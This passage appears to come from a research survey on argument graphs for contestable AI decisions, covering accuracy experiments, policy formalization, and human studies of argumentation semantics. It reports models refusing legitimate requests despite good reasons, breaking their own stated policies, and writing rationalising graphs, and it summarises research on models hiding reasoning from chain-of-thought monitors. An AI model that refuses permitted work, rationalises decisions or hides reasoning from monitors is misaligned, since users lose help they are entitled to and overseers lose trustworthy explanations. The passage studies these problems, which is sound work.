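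With a neutral starting score, the best graph is only about as accurate as DeepSeek's direct answer. Adding the decision model's score makes the graph more accurate than either model alone, but it beats the decision model by 1.4 points, or 31 of 2,186 questions. The percentages for the separate datasets imply that 22 of those 31 were Supreme Court cases, where a majority vote among five direct answers was more accurate than the graph (83.6% against 81.0%). When DeepSeek supplied everything, including the starting score, the graph reached 75.3%, less than a majority vote with the same model. DeepSeek also ran without its extended reasoning mode, so the graph's lead over a model that reasons at length before answering could be smaller or reversed.

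The graph's effect on accuracy depended on how confident the decision model was in its first answer. Where the model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33, slightly lowering accuracy. The reported change in accuracy implies that this group contained about 1,270 questions. On the remaining 900 or so, the graph corrected 39 more mistakes than it introduced, raising accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

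One of the corrected cases was a debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The decision model gave a score of only 0.385 to the claim that the side in favour would gain more support from the audience. Two speakers' arguments against that claim relied on emotional stories. According to two rebuttals in the graph, such stories may prove nothing about the drugs, and may only reassure people who already object rather than win over undecided listeners. The rebuttals raised the claim's final strength from 0.492 to 0.526, which gave the correct answer. A reviewer could check that reasoning in a minute. But the increase was only 0.034, and slightly different scores would have reversed the result.

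### Computing the answer or asking a judge

Han and colleagues tested whether the arguments are useful without the formal calculation by giving the same stored arguments to DeepSeek as a judge. Given only the text of the arguments, DeepSeek got 73.9% right, slightly below its score without them. Given the whole graph, with all the scores and weights and the decision model's starting score, it got 75.1%. Applying the semantics to the same graph gave 78.4%, and counting how many speakers' arguments were on each side gave 71.8%.

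Because only the last step differs, this is the most direct evidence so far that the calculation itself contributes to accuracy. However, the judge did worse than the decision model whose score it was given, so it would have done better by ignoring the arguments and copying that score. Some of DF-QuAD's advantage may come from only adjusting the starting score, and a judge told to keep to the starting score unless the arguments were strong might do just as well.

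The result is encouraging for contestability. If a model makes the final decision, a user may refute every objection in the graph and still get the same refusal. The proofs that a correction never moves the decision in the wrong direction apply only when the decision is computed from the graph by the argumentation semantics.

*ARGORA* combines the two approaches. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini, acting as experts, each propose an answer and then argue about the proposals. The system builds one graph for each answer, drops arguments worded too similarly to existing ones, and picks the answer with the highest final strength. A judge model that sees a summary of the discussion, but not the graph or its scores, then rates the answers separately. If the judge is more confident in a different answer, the system looks for an arrow whose deletion would make the graphs' top answer match the judge's. It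 switches answers if the deletion brings the graphs closer to the judge's ratings without changing the rest of the graph too much.

On seven sets of exam and reasoning questions, *ARGORA* beat the best baseline on four, tied on one and lost on two. Its largest gain was on questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 88.2% against 82.6%. When the experts disagreed, the answer with the highest base score was sometimes changed by the calculation on the graph, and on six of the seven sets this corrected more wrong choices than it made right choices wrong. However, the comparison with the baselines favours *ARGORA*. The baseline that takes a majority of three answers ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. It also used only as many answers as there were experts, although a discussion requires many more calls to the model.

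The judge's intervention changed accuracy by at most half a point on any set, but it does affect what the graph explains. After a switch, the edited graph supports the final answer, but the judge's ratings caused the switch, and the system chose the deleted arrow to fit them. An overseer who saw only the edited graph would therefore get an unfaithful explanation. *ARGORA* reports its overrides, so the original graph need not be lost.

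The same technique of deleting an arrow and recalculating is better used to measure how much the winning answer depended on each argument, as *ARGORA* does. A user who wants to contest the decision could start with the argument it depended on most.

### When documents disagree

Many AI assistants retrieve documents before they answer, and these documents may be irrelevant, contradictory or false. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) treats each retrieved passage as an argument. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. It discards the irrelevant passages, then labels which of the rest support or contradict each other. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5, and the quadratic energy model computes the result.

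Without links between the passages, this would be a majority vote. All passages would have a strength of 0.5, and the claim would count as true whenever at least as many passages supported it as contradicted it. The links let passages strengthen or weaken one another. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the links raised accuracy but also made the results vary more with the wording of the prompt.

ArgRAG was the most accurate method in every comparison in its paper. GPT-4.1-mini judged 84% of health claims correctly without documents. Ordinary retrieval of ten passages lowered that to 67%, and ArgRAG raised it to 90%. The passages for these claims came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and those for a second set of claims, about politics, came from Reddit discussions. Ordinary retrieval was less accurate than no retrieval on both sets with all three models. ArgRAG's large lead over ordinary retrieval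 therefore shows mainly that the graph protected the model from bad evidence. Its lead over the model without documents was smaller, between 0.6 and 8 percentage points.

Han and colleagues found the opposite on three other sets of claims. ArgRAG was 3 to 16 points less accurate than ordinary retrieval, and less accurate than DeepSeek with no documents. The two studies used different models and evidence, so they do not strictly contradict each other. A likely explanation is that labelling a passage "supports" or "contradicts" discards most of its content. This loss helps a model that is easily misled by what it reads but hurts one that can judge the passages for itself.

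Their alternative, Qlt-Arg, keeps the passages and uses the graph as a guide. A decision model scores how credible each passage is. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other, and a program computes the grounded extension. DeepSeek then gives the answer after seeing all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of the accepted ones. The results with ten passages were:

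| | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without documents | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg in every case | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg only if it rejects a passage | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Share of cases where it accepts every passage | 73.1% | 81.9% | 93.5% |

The differences are so small because the grounded extension contained all the evidence in 73% to 94% of cases (last row). In those cases, DeepSeek was told to accept everything, so the semantics did nothing to settle the decision. On CONFACT, a dataset about conflicting evidence, Qlt-Arg scored 8.5 points higher than the decision model reading the same passages when the extension left out some evidence, and 2.5 points higher when it left out none.

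Han and colleagues therefore used Qlt-Arg only when the extension rejects a passage, and ordinary retrieval otherwise. With that rule, the method beat ordinary retrieval on all three sets, though by only one claim on CONFACT. They based the rule on results from these same sets, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

The graph worked especially well on the question of whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the body of the same report attributed the tear to violent vomiting. The decision model scored the body at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the body attacked the headline and the grounded extension rejected it. DeepSeek had answered yes with ordinary retrieval, but it correctly answered no when given the scores and the list of accepted passages.

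The credibility scores seem essential to this. On CONFACT, DeepSeek's accuracy was 78.2% with neither the scores nor the list of accepted passages, 76.7% with only the list, and 78.5% with only the scores. The list helped only when accompanied by the scores, which give some indication of why passages were accepted.

ArgCheck, an earlier fact-checking system that Han and colleagues describe, ranks evidence by the priority of its source and also uses the grounded extension to guide a model's judgement. A published ranking of sources would be easier to contest than a separate number for every passage. But the ranking alone could not have settled the pepper case, because the headline and the body had the same source.

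In Qlt-Arg, attacks always run from a higher score to a lower one, so they never form a cycle and nothing is ever undecided. If two contradictory passages have equal scores, neither attacks the other and the extension accepts both. The lack of undecided cases would matter more for permissions than for facts. A system that passes undecided cases to a person would never get one from this graph, even when the evidence is evenly split.

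### One correction and 360 patients

These systems allow only local contestation, because they build a new graph for each question. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* tests ArgEval, a system that builds its graphs in advance. A language model writes one general graph for each of nine treatments, using four clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Each argument has a condition, such as the patient being 65 or older. For a new patient, the model only extracts the relevant facts from the case description. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions do not hold and uses the rest to compute how strongly to recommend each treatment.

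The test used 360 invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, three tumour locations, five levels of general fitness, three results of a genetic test and two sexes. Rules reviewed by an oncologist labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, giving 3,240 labels in total. The main measure was the share of these labels that the system's scores matched.

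Two plain models, given the same guidelines and asked to score each treatment, matched 86% and 88% of the labels. Sixteen versions of ArgEval averaged 73%, ranging from 44% to 88%. Two versions, both using Qwen3-30B, did better than the plain model they used. The settings that worked best with Qwen3-30B gave 88%, but only 70% with the other model, gpt-oss-20b. A designer would therefore need labelled cases to find a good version, and these don't exist for many policies.

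The measure is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 counts as a match for "recommended", from 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended", and from 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended". The designers made the ranges overlap to reflect medical uncertainty, but if the end points count, a system that scored every treatment 0.5 would match every label. Most of the weakest versions let the model choose the treatment's base score instead of starting it at 0.5. The designers suggest that a treatment with a high base score can keep a high score even for patients it doesn't suit. The scoring ranges may have added to the difference, since a graph that starts at 0.5 stays there when no arguments apply. A second measure compares the order of the recommendations with the correct order, so it doesn't reward a constant score. On that measure, the better versions of ArgEval slightly outperformed the plain models.

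ArgEval's clearest advantage is that it generates fewer tokens (word fragments). It generated between 0.6 and 2.3 million for the whole test, compared with 5.4 and 6.6 million for the plain models and about 20 million or more for ArgLLM, adapted to the same task. ArgEval generates fewer because the model does most of its writing once, when it produces the general graphs.

The designers then contested one recommendation from a version of the system that matched 80% of the labels. The patient was an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The system scored both surgery and a long course of radiotherapy at 0.51, but neither suited him.

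For radiotherapy, the graph contained the right objection, that a shorter course is usually better for older patients, but four supporting arguments outweighed it. The designers lowered the base scores of the supporting arguments from around 0.9 to 0.75 and raised those of the two attacking arguments from 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.97 and 0.90. Under DF-QuAD, this moves the treatment's final strength from 0.515 to just under 0.5. The surgery mistake arose outside the graph, which contained the arguments against operating, because the model did not identify a tumour in the thalamus as meeting their conditions. The designers added a sentence about this to the description the model used to extract the relevant fact, and the score for surgery fell to 0.02.

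After both changes, the share of matching labels across all 360 patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, a net gain of about 250 labels. This is a real case of global contestation. The changes also brought this version level with the plain model, which had matched 87.75% of the labels.

Some of that spread comes from the design of the test. A third of the patients had tumours in the thalamus, and each was matched with a patient who differed only in sex. Real cases vary more, so a correction that suits one might suit fewer of the others. The people making the correction also knew the right answers, and they changed six scores until one treatment fell below the threshold. The designers define global contestability as the possibility that contesting one case improves performance on others, so the effect of each correction on other cases has to be measured. Nobody tested a mistaken correction, which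 would presumably spread just as far through the shared graph.

### From fact-checking to refusals

These experiments cover fact-checking, exam questions, predicting who won a debate and choosing a treatment. None of them tests decisions about whether an assistant should help with a request. ArgEval comes closest, because it applies a written policy to individual cases. A company could replace the clinical guidelines with its rules on what an assistant may do, and age and tumour location with facts such as the type of account or the purpose of the request. However, the assistant would often have to trust what users say about their purpose, whereas a patient's age is in the records.

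Accuracy is also the wrong measure for permissions, because it counts every mistake equally. A system that corrects 31 answers overall could still be worse than before if the mistakes it adds are wrong permissions. A test on refusals would have to measure wrong permissions and wrong refusals separately, at a threshold that reflects how harmful each is. It would also need labels, and reviewers may disagree about a borderline request in a way they do not about who won a debate.

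The evidence in these tests came from people who were not trying to influence the system. Even the misinformation in the Reddit passages was not written to make ArgRAG accept a claim. A user who wants a refusal lifted has an incentive to supply more arguments, which would help them under a method that does little more than count passages.

Two of Han and colleagues' findings seem the most likely to carry over to AI safety decisions. First, arguments from the people involved work better than arguments invented to fill both sides. In a dispute over a refusal, this would mean building the graph from the user's stated reasons and the text of the policy. Second, the graph helps when the first judgement is uncertain and does slight harm when it is confident, which suggests using graphs only for borderline requests. That would also save money, but confident refusals would then be made without a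 graph. A graph the assistant wrote only after a user objected could guide the review, but it would not be a faithful explanation of the original refusal.

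## Experiments on whether models write correct graphs and follow their own rules

A correct calculation on a wrong graph can produce a wrong decision, and the accuracy tests covered only the decisions. To check the graph itself, researchers need to know what a correct one would contain. They can use artificial problems, for which a program can work out the right answers.

### Tests with a solver as examiner

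Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, generated 1,440 problems in ASPIC+, 120 for each of twelve tasks. In six tasks the model analyses or writes a theory, for example by listing the claims that the grounded extension accepts or finding the attack that defeats a claim. One of these six, formalization, is the closest to what an assistant would need. The model reads a description in controlled language and writes a theory that must behave like the intended one when a program runs it. In the other six tasks the model changes a theory to produce a required result, such as getting a rejected claim accepted.

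Deveci and colleagues also checked the scoring program against a second, independently written one. Both programs gave identical acceptance statuses in all 11,400 evaluations, which is good evidence that the calculation itself is reliable.

They tested 18 models, but not Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. The table shows how often five of the models solved a problem completely, each at its best setting.

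| Model | All problems | Simplest third | Most complex third | Last link | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 88% | 77% | 93% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 63% | 77% | 50% | 71% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45% | 58% | 35% | 51% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39% | 59% | 26% | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29% | 45% | 16% | 35% | 23% |

Many wrong answers were nearly right. When DeepSeek had to give the status of several claims, it scored 90% on a measure that gives partial credit but got only 34% of the problems entirely right. The failures were rarely just formatting problems, since across 20 of the model settings, only 6 of 11,671 failed answers on the analysis tasks were correct but in the wrong layout.

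An answer with only one wrong status can still lead to the wrong decision if that status settles the request. On the status task, mistakes were associated with long derivations and with claims whose correct status was undecided. An assistant that worked out for itself which claims to accept might therefore miss the cases it should pass to a person.

A designer can avoid these mistakes by having a program do the calculation, but somebody still has to supply the priorities. In one task, models had to add priorities that would produce a requested set of outcomes. Under weakest link, all of these problems required a priority between premises. No model solved more than 27% of them at any setting, and at most settings a model solved no more than 2 of 60. The nurse's dispute about whether her distressed words were a quotation also depended on a priority between premises.

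Deveci and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding it for answers that the solver accepted. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20% to 53%. The rate rose from 24% to 80% on tasks that involve changing a theory to get a required result, but only from 16% to 27% on analysis tasks, which involve working out what a given graph implies.

### From ordinary prose to rules and attacks

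Formalization in *ArgGYM* has a right answer because it can be compared with an intended theory. A company's written policy usually comes without such a theory. Suppose the health assistant's policy says "take extra care with nurses' requests when the message sounds distressed". A model could write this as a reason to doubt that the user is a nurse, like rule d4 earlier, or as a reason to refuse that outranks the rule that nurses get answers. Under both versions, the assistant refuses a distressed user who merely says she is a nurse, but only the second makes it refuse a distressed nurse who has logged in with a hospital account.

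Some systems already divide the work between a language model and a solver. Deveci and colleagues describe one such system, Fang and colleagues' LLM-ASPIC+, in which the model matches the rules to the case and reasons with them, and an ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts.

A solver can also help with the translation. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) have a model translate text into answer set programming, a language for rules with exceptions, and use feedback from the solver to correct the translation over several rounds. This feedback can expose a program that doesn't run or has no solution, but not a rule that runs and misstates the policy, because the solver has no access to what the policy's writers meant.

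Models do better when the text states which rule takes priority in a conflict. On BoardgameQA, a set of questions with contradictory information and explicit preferences for resolving it, Qwen3.5-4B answered 93% correctly even before it was trained on *ArgGYM*. A company that wants a model to formalize its policy should therefore probably start by stating these priorities in the policy.

The arguments in a dispute may also have to be extracted from free text, such as a user's complaint. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2025) describes a system that finds the statements in a document and decides, for each pair, whether one supports, attacks or has no bearing on the other. On student essays, the best model marked the exact start and end of statements with an F1 score of 0.87. (F1 combines the share of a program's findings that are correct with the share of the true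 items that it finds.) On short argumentative texts in which the statements were already marked, the best model classified the relations with an F1 of 0.81. The working system used a much smaller model, which was cheaper and scored 0.79.

The smaller model missed about 30% of the attacks. One missed attack can reverse a decision, as the engineer's graph shows. If a program misses that c (the engineer has the administrator's credentials) attacks b (nobody has shown that he owns the product), the assistant refuses the fix as if he had never replied. If the program instead misses that b attacks a, its graph has no attack on a, and the assistant makes the fix for anyone who asks.

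False arrows could be a bigger problem in long documents. The smaller model also found a relation in about 19% of the pairs that had none. A document with 100 statements has 9,900 ordered pairs, most of them presumably unrelated, so the same error rate would add well over a thousand false arrows. The real number may be much lower, because distant statements may be easier to recognise as unrelated and Cakar and Kristensson can restrict the comparison to nearby sections. They did not measure the number of false arrows in long documents.

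Their scores measure agreement with people who annotated texts by human writers, so a high score means that the program finds the arguments a careful reader would find. When a language model wrote the text, the program may find every argument in it and still not show which of them, if any, made the model refuse.

### Models that break the policies they state

A designer might try to obtain the rules by asking the model what its policy is. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested how well such statements match behaviour. She put five questions to each of four older models about each of 45 categories of harm, including when it refuses, when it helps and whether the phrasing of a request makes a difference. A judge model sorted the answers into absolute rules, rules with conditions, and rules that also depend on phrasing. Mittal then gave the same models 450 prompts classed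 as harmful and 9,000 reworded versions of them, in new conversations that did not mention the stated policies. (She also used sets of harmless prompts, but these produced no violations.)

| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Behaviour matching the stated rule | Refusals, original wording | Refusals, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 55% | 67% | 23% |
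| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 29% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 25% | 56% | 19% |

o4-mini followed its stated rules most often, but for 13 categories it gave no usable policy, and the score leaves these out. The models also described quite different policies. All four stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories.

The audit probably exaggerates how badly the models behaved, because some of the "harmful" prompts are harmless. DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. The audit counts this as a violation, but the policy seems more at fault than the post. Mittal calls the judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, external, although it is one of the four models under test. A second judge agreed with 87% of its classifications of the rules.

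The fall in refusals after rewording is the better evidence about consistency because it does not depend on the stated policies. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, though. A program searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counted a substantial response without any as compliance. Some of the rewordings were translations, one of them into Chinese. If the listed phrases were all in English, like the published examples, the program would have counted a long refusal in Chinese as compliance.

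A model's description of its own policy is a poor first draft of a rule set. Rules taken from DeepSeek's answers, for example, would ban posts about Hinduism that the model now writes without harm. Designers need to check the description against real requests before turning it into a rule.

### When a good reason changes nothing

Contesting a refusal is pointless if the model can discuss the user's reason and then ignore it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) examined this with invented requests for help getting around a rule. In most of the 1,290 cases, the rule was defeated because the body behind it had no authority to make it, the rule was unfair or unfairly applied, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. A filter kept only cases whose injustice a moderate observer would see at once.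 In the control cases, the rule was fair and the user had no good excuse.

Models from seven families, tested in 18 configurations, failed to help with 75.4% of requests to get around a defeated rule. This figure includes responses that offered sympathy or legal alternatives but not the help requested. Some caution is reasonable, since more than half of these requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but the models still refused 59.6% of the rest. They helped in 4.2% of the control cases, so they distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules. Grok-4 most often helped users get around defeated rules (58%), but it also helped with a third of the attempts to evade fair ones.

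In 57.5% of the responses about defeated rules, the model discussed whether the reason undermined the rule. This hardly affected whether it helped. The published rates imply that models helped in about 26% of cases with this discussion and 23% of cases without it. A model can discuss a reason without accepting it, and human reviewers found that the judge model gave too much credit for discussion. The models may also have had other objections, such as the legal risk to the user.

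An argument graph would help separate these possibilities. If the graph contains the argument that a landlord had no authority to make a rule, and nothing attacks that argument, the rule can no longer support a refusal. The assistant can then refuse only on some other ground, which has to be in the graph, where the tenant can answer it. In the refusals that Pattison and colleagues collected, the user can win the argument about the rule and still be refused.

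### What fixed rules would repair

With a fixed set of rules and a fixed semantics, the same facts always lead to the same verdict. The model's part is to extract the facts from the message. If r(t) is the set of facts that the model finds in a message t, and g is the calculation, then

verdict = g(r(t))

Politeness, dialect and spelling can then affect the outcome only by changing r(t).

A model can easily reach different verdicts on two versions of the same request. Suppose a user asks the health assistant which dose of paracetamol is dangerous, and it refuses. The user then writes a story in which a character swallows a whole packet, and asks whether she will live until morning. If the model does not read this as a question about dangerous doses, the rule against answering never applies. The risk of a mismatch also grows with the number of facts. If a decision depends on six facts, and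 the model reads each one the same way in both versions 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six will match in only about 74% of pairs. The verdict may still be the same in some of the remaining pairs, since not every fact is decisive.

A rule set would reduce the inconsistency that Mittal found only if extracting facts is less sensitive to wording than refusing is. It may well be, because "Does this message ask for a dose?" is a narrower question than "Should I refuse?", and people can label the right answer more easily. A direct test would have a model extract only the facts from her original and reworded prompts, compute the verdicts from those facts, and compare how often the verdicts change with how often the model's ordinary refusals change. Neither Mittal nor Deveci and colleagues ran such a test.

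Even if the extraction were no more stable, its mistakes would be easier to correct. A reviewer can see that the premise about the dose is missing and clarify how the model should recognise such questions. The ArgEval paper reports a correction of this kind for tumours in the thalamus.

### Two senses of faithfulness

When a model writes a graph and a program computes the verdict from it, calling the graph a faithful explanation can mean two things.

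The graph faithfully explains the verdict because the program used only the graph to reach it. For example, when the tenant asked for help with her lock, the burglary objection's score of 0.9 led to the refusal.

But the graph may not show why the model wrote that objection or scored it so high. Perhaps the tenant wrote in broken English, and the model would have given the same objection 0.6 if her message had been fluent. The graph contains nothing about her English. Even if she showed that burglars seldom pick locks, the model might produce a new objection with a high score, because her English would still be affecting its output.

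Researchers have studied a similar problem in chains of thought, the text models write while they reason. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that some misbehaviour escapes notice and that the method may stop working as models change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), supports the warning with pre-release tests showing that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

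One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit among models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

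In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to continue to become harder as models become more intelligent. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

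None of this research examined argument graphs, but it makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model decides to refuse first and then writes a graph that produces the refusal. Writing such a graph takes the skill of changing a theory until a chosen claim is accepted or rejected. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, learned this skill in training and succeeded about nine times in ten on three tasks of that kind.

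An overseer can test for hidden influences without seeing inside the model. She can change a detail that should not matter, such as the quality of the tenant's English, and have the model write the graph again. If the burglary score regularly rises, something outside the graph is affecting it. This works only for influences she thinks to test.

### Checking the reasons without seeing inside the model

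Cakar and Kristensson reply that people are black boxes too, since nobody can observe the processes in another person's brain. Society manages by asking people for arguments and evidence that others can check. They want to hold AI systems to the same standard and treat the argument as the explanation, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

This is a strong reply for a single decision. Suppose an assistant refuses to give the manager the personnel file because the employee has an open complaint. A reviewer can look up the complaint, read the rule and confirm that the rule has priority. If these checks succeed and no good counterargument is missing, the refusal is justified, even if the model wrote the graph for some other reason. Similarly, a judge's ruling can be legally correct although she disliked the defendant.

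The reply is less convincing for numerical graphs. A reviewer can check whether a complaint exists, but no record shows whether the burglary objection deserves a score of 0.9 or 0.6. The score is the model's judgment, so she has good reason to ask what influenced it.

It also covers only the decisions that someone has checked. To predict how an assistant will handle next week's requests, an overseer needs to know what drives its choices, and a justified refusal is weak evidence about that. A model biased against certain users could refuse each of them for a sound reason but overlook that reason with everyone else. Each graph would pass inspection on its own, and the bias would appear only when someone compared cases.

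Omissions are the hardest thing to check, because every argument in a graph can be true while the decisive one is missing. Cakar and Kristensson's system looks for statements that contradict a list of facts, but in their demonstration they wrote the list and chose facts that contradicted the document. In practice, someone has to know which facts to list. A user who is wrongly refused has good reason to supply the missing argument, but when the assistant wrongly agrees, the user is usually content and the person who may be harmed never sees the graph.

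## Studies of how people read, judge and contest arguments

A reviewer who checks an assistant's argument graph has to interpret it much as the program does. If she thinks an objection still counts after the program has rejected it, she will look for mistakes in the wrong place. Since 2010, several experiments have compared human judgements of arguments with the verdicts of formal argumentation, using everyday or invented topics rather than refusals by AI systems.

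### A defeated objection still does some damage

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested 20 people whom they approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. One of their six topics was a car:

- A: The car's battery is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: Somebody changed the battery today, so it is working.
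- C: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Participants rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average across topics was 5.9 when they had read only A, 4.0 when they had also read B, and 5.2 when they had read all three. C therefore restored about 63% of the confidence that B had removed, whereas in Dung's theory A recovers completely.

One possible reason is that C did not fully refute B. In a separate check with 18 people, C lowered confidence in B's conclusion only from 5.1 to 4.1, close to the middle of the scale. Under a gradual semantics such as DF-QuAD, a weakened attacker still lowers the strength of its target, so the target should recover only partly. Participants in *Enumerating Preferred Extensions* (2018) tended to agree with a probabilistic semantics, which also suggests that people judge arguments by degree.

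Rahwan and colleagues suggested another reason why confidence recovers only partly: reading one objection prompts people to think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the experiment online and tested this idea. Among the 103 people who finished the original version, confidence again recovered only partly, to 5.2 from a starting level of 5.6. Another 96 people saw all three arguments at once, so no objection came as a surprise, but their average was no higher (5.1). Another 110 people first read the general rules behind the arguments, which alerted them to possible objections from the start. They gave higher ratings throughout, but their confidence did not recover fully either. These results cast doubt on the explanation.

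Rahwan and colleagues conclude that software that argues with people may do better not to reveal an objection, even one it can answer. That advice is reasonable for persuasion but bad for oversight, because training an assistant to win users' approval could teach it to leave answered objections out of its graphs. A reviewer would then be unable to check whether the answers were good.

### Which semantics predicts people best

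All the standard semantics give the same result for the car, but they differ on floating reinstatement, in which B attacks A, and C and D attack both B and each other. In one of Rahwan and colleagues' examples, A is the argument that Cody cannot escape by flying, B that he flies because he is a bird, C that he is a rabbit, and D that he is a cat. C and D cannot both be true, but either would refute B. Every argument in this graph has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and A is undecided. A is in both preferred extensions, one of which contains C and the other D.

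In a second experiment with 47 people, confidence in A recovered as much under floating reinstatement as under simple reinstatement. This result favours preferred over grounded semantics.

Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, asked 130 students in Luxembourg to mark arguments as accepted, rejected or undecided. The students answered alone, discussed the arguments in small groups, and then gave a final answer alone. Sixty of them judged cases of floating reinstatement, in which preferred and grounded semantics disagree about two arguments. For those two arguments, preferred semantics predicted at least 97.5% of final answers when the topic was scientific or mathematical, while grounded semantics predicted at most 2.5%. For news reports, the figures were 67.5% and 27.5%.

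Of the other 70 students, 45 saw a simple reinstatement graph, and most of them accepted A, as every semantics predicts. The remaining 25 saw a graph in which C, D and E attack one another in a ring, each of them also attacks B, and B attacks A. Grounded and preferred semantics leave all five arguments undecided. The less familiar CF2 semantics works through the graph in the direction of the attacks. When it reaches a ring, it picks as many arguments as it can without a conflict, even if they cannot defend themselves, and deletes whatever they attack. Here it can pick any one of C, D and E, and each choice deletes B, so A is always accepted. CF2 predicted 56% of these 25 students' answers about A and B, against 12% for the other two semantics. The remaining 32% matched none of the three.

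The ranking changed when the problems were harder. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019), Cramer and Guillaume gave 61 students sets of three to eight arguments in which islanders accuse one another of lying about buried treasure. The students saw the arguments as both text and a graph, and again discussed their answers in groups.

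| Semantics | Answers predicted, all 61 students | Answers predicted, 27 students who departed from grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75% | 80% |
| Grounded | 75% | 73% |
| Preferred | 68% | 74% |

Grounded semantics did well here partly because it leaves 48 of the study's 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" on every line would match it 80% of the time. Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students whose own answers often conflicted. Of the other 49, 22 never gave a coherent answer that differed from grounded semantics, and Cramer and Guillaume suspect that these students simply chose "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. The right-hand column covers the remaining 27, for whom CF2 was clearly the best predictor. CF2 did worse than some other semantics on only two arguments, both in a graph that contains a ring of six arguments.

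CF2 therefore has the best record overall. But an assistant that used it would lose some of the guarantees described earlier, because CF2 can violate closure when the arguments come from ASPIC+ rules.

Rebuttal involves a similar trade-off. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) cites an empirical study by Yu, Xu and Liao (2018), which found that unrestricted rebuttal, where an argument may attack the conclusion of a strict rule, is closer to how people evaluate arguments. But ASPIC−, which allows unrestricted rebuttal, keeps its guarantees only under grounded semantics, which predicted hardly any of the Luxembourg students' answers about floating reinstatement in science and mathematics.

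### When people and the semantics disagree

A mismatch may mean only that people had a different graph in mind. In pilot studies, Cramer and Guillaume showed Rahwan and colleagues' arguments to 27 students and 14 specialists in formal argumentation. Rahwan and colleagues had intended most attacks to run one way, but only 17% of the students' judgements and 44% of the specialists' agreed. Most participants saw "the battery is working" and "the battery is not working" as attacking each other. If B and C also attack each other, A is no longer in the grounded extension. The incomplete recovery of confidence might then be a sensible response to a graph the experimenters did not intend.

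People also use knowledge that the graph leaves out when they judge arguments. One of the news arguments claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion. In the simple reinstatement case, every semantics accepts that argument, but only 40% of the students did. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* that people agreed with the formal verdict in most cases. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues list this study among those in which background knowledge may have affected the answers.

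Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues argue that a semantics would not be refuted merely because people had the right graph in mind and still disagreed with it, since a theory of how people should reason can differ from how they do reason. For example, people are notoriously bad with probabilities, but this is not treated as a reason to change probability theory. In their view, a semantics needs its own philosophical justification, although it should use concepts that people find natural.

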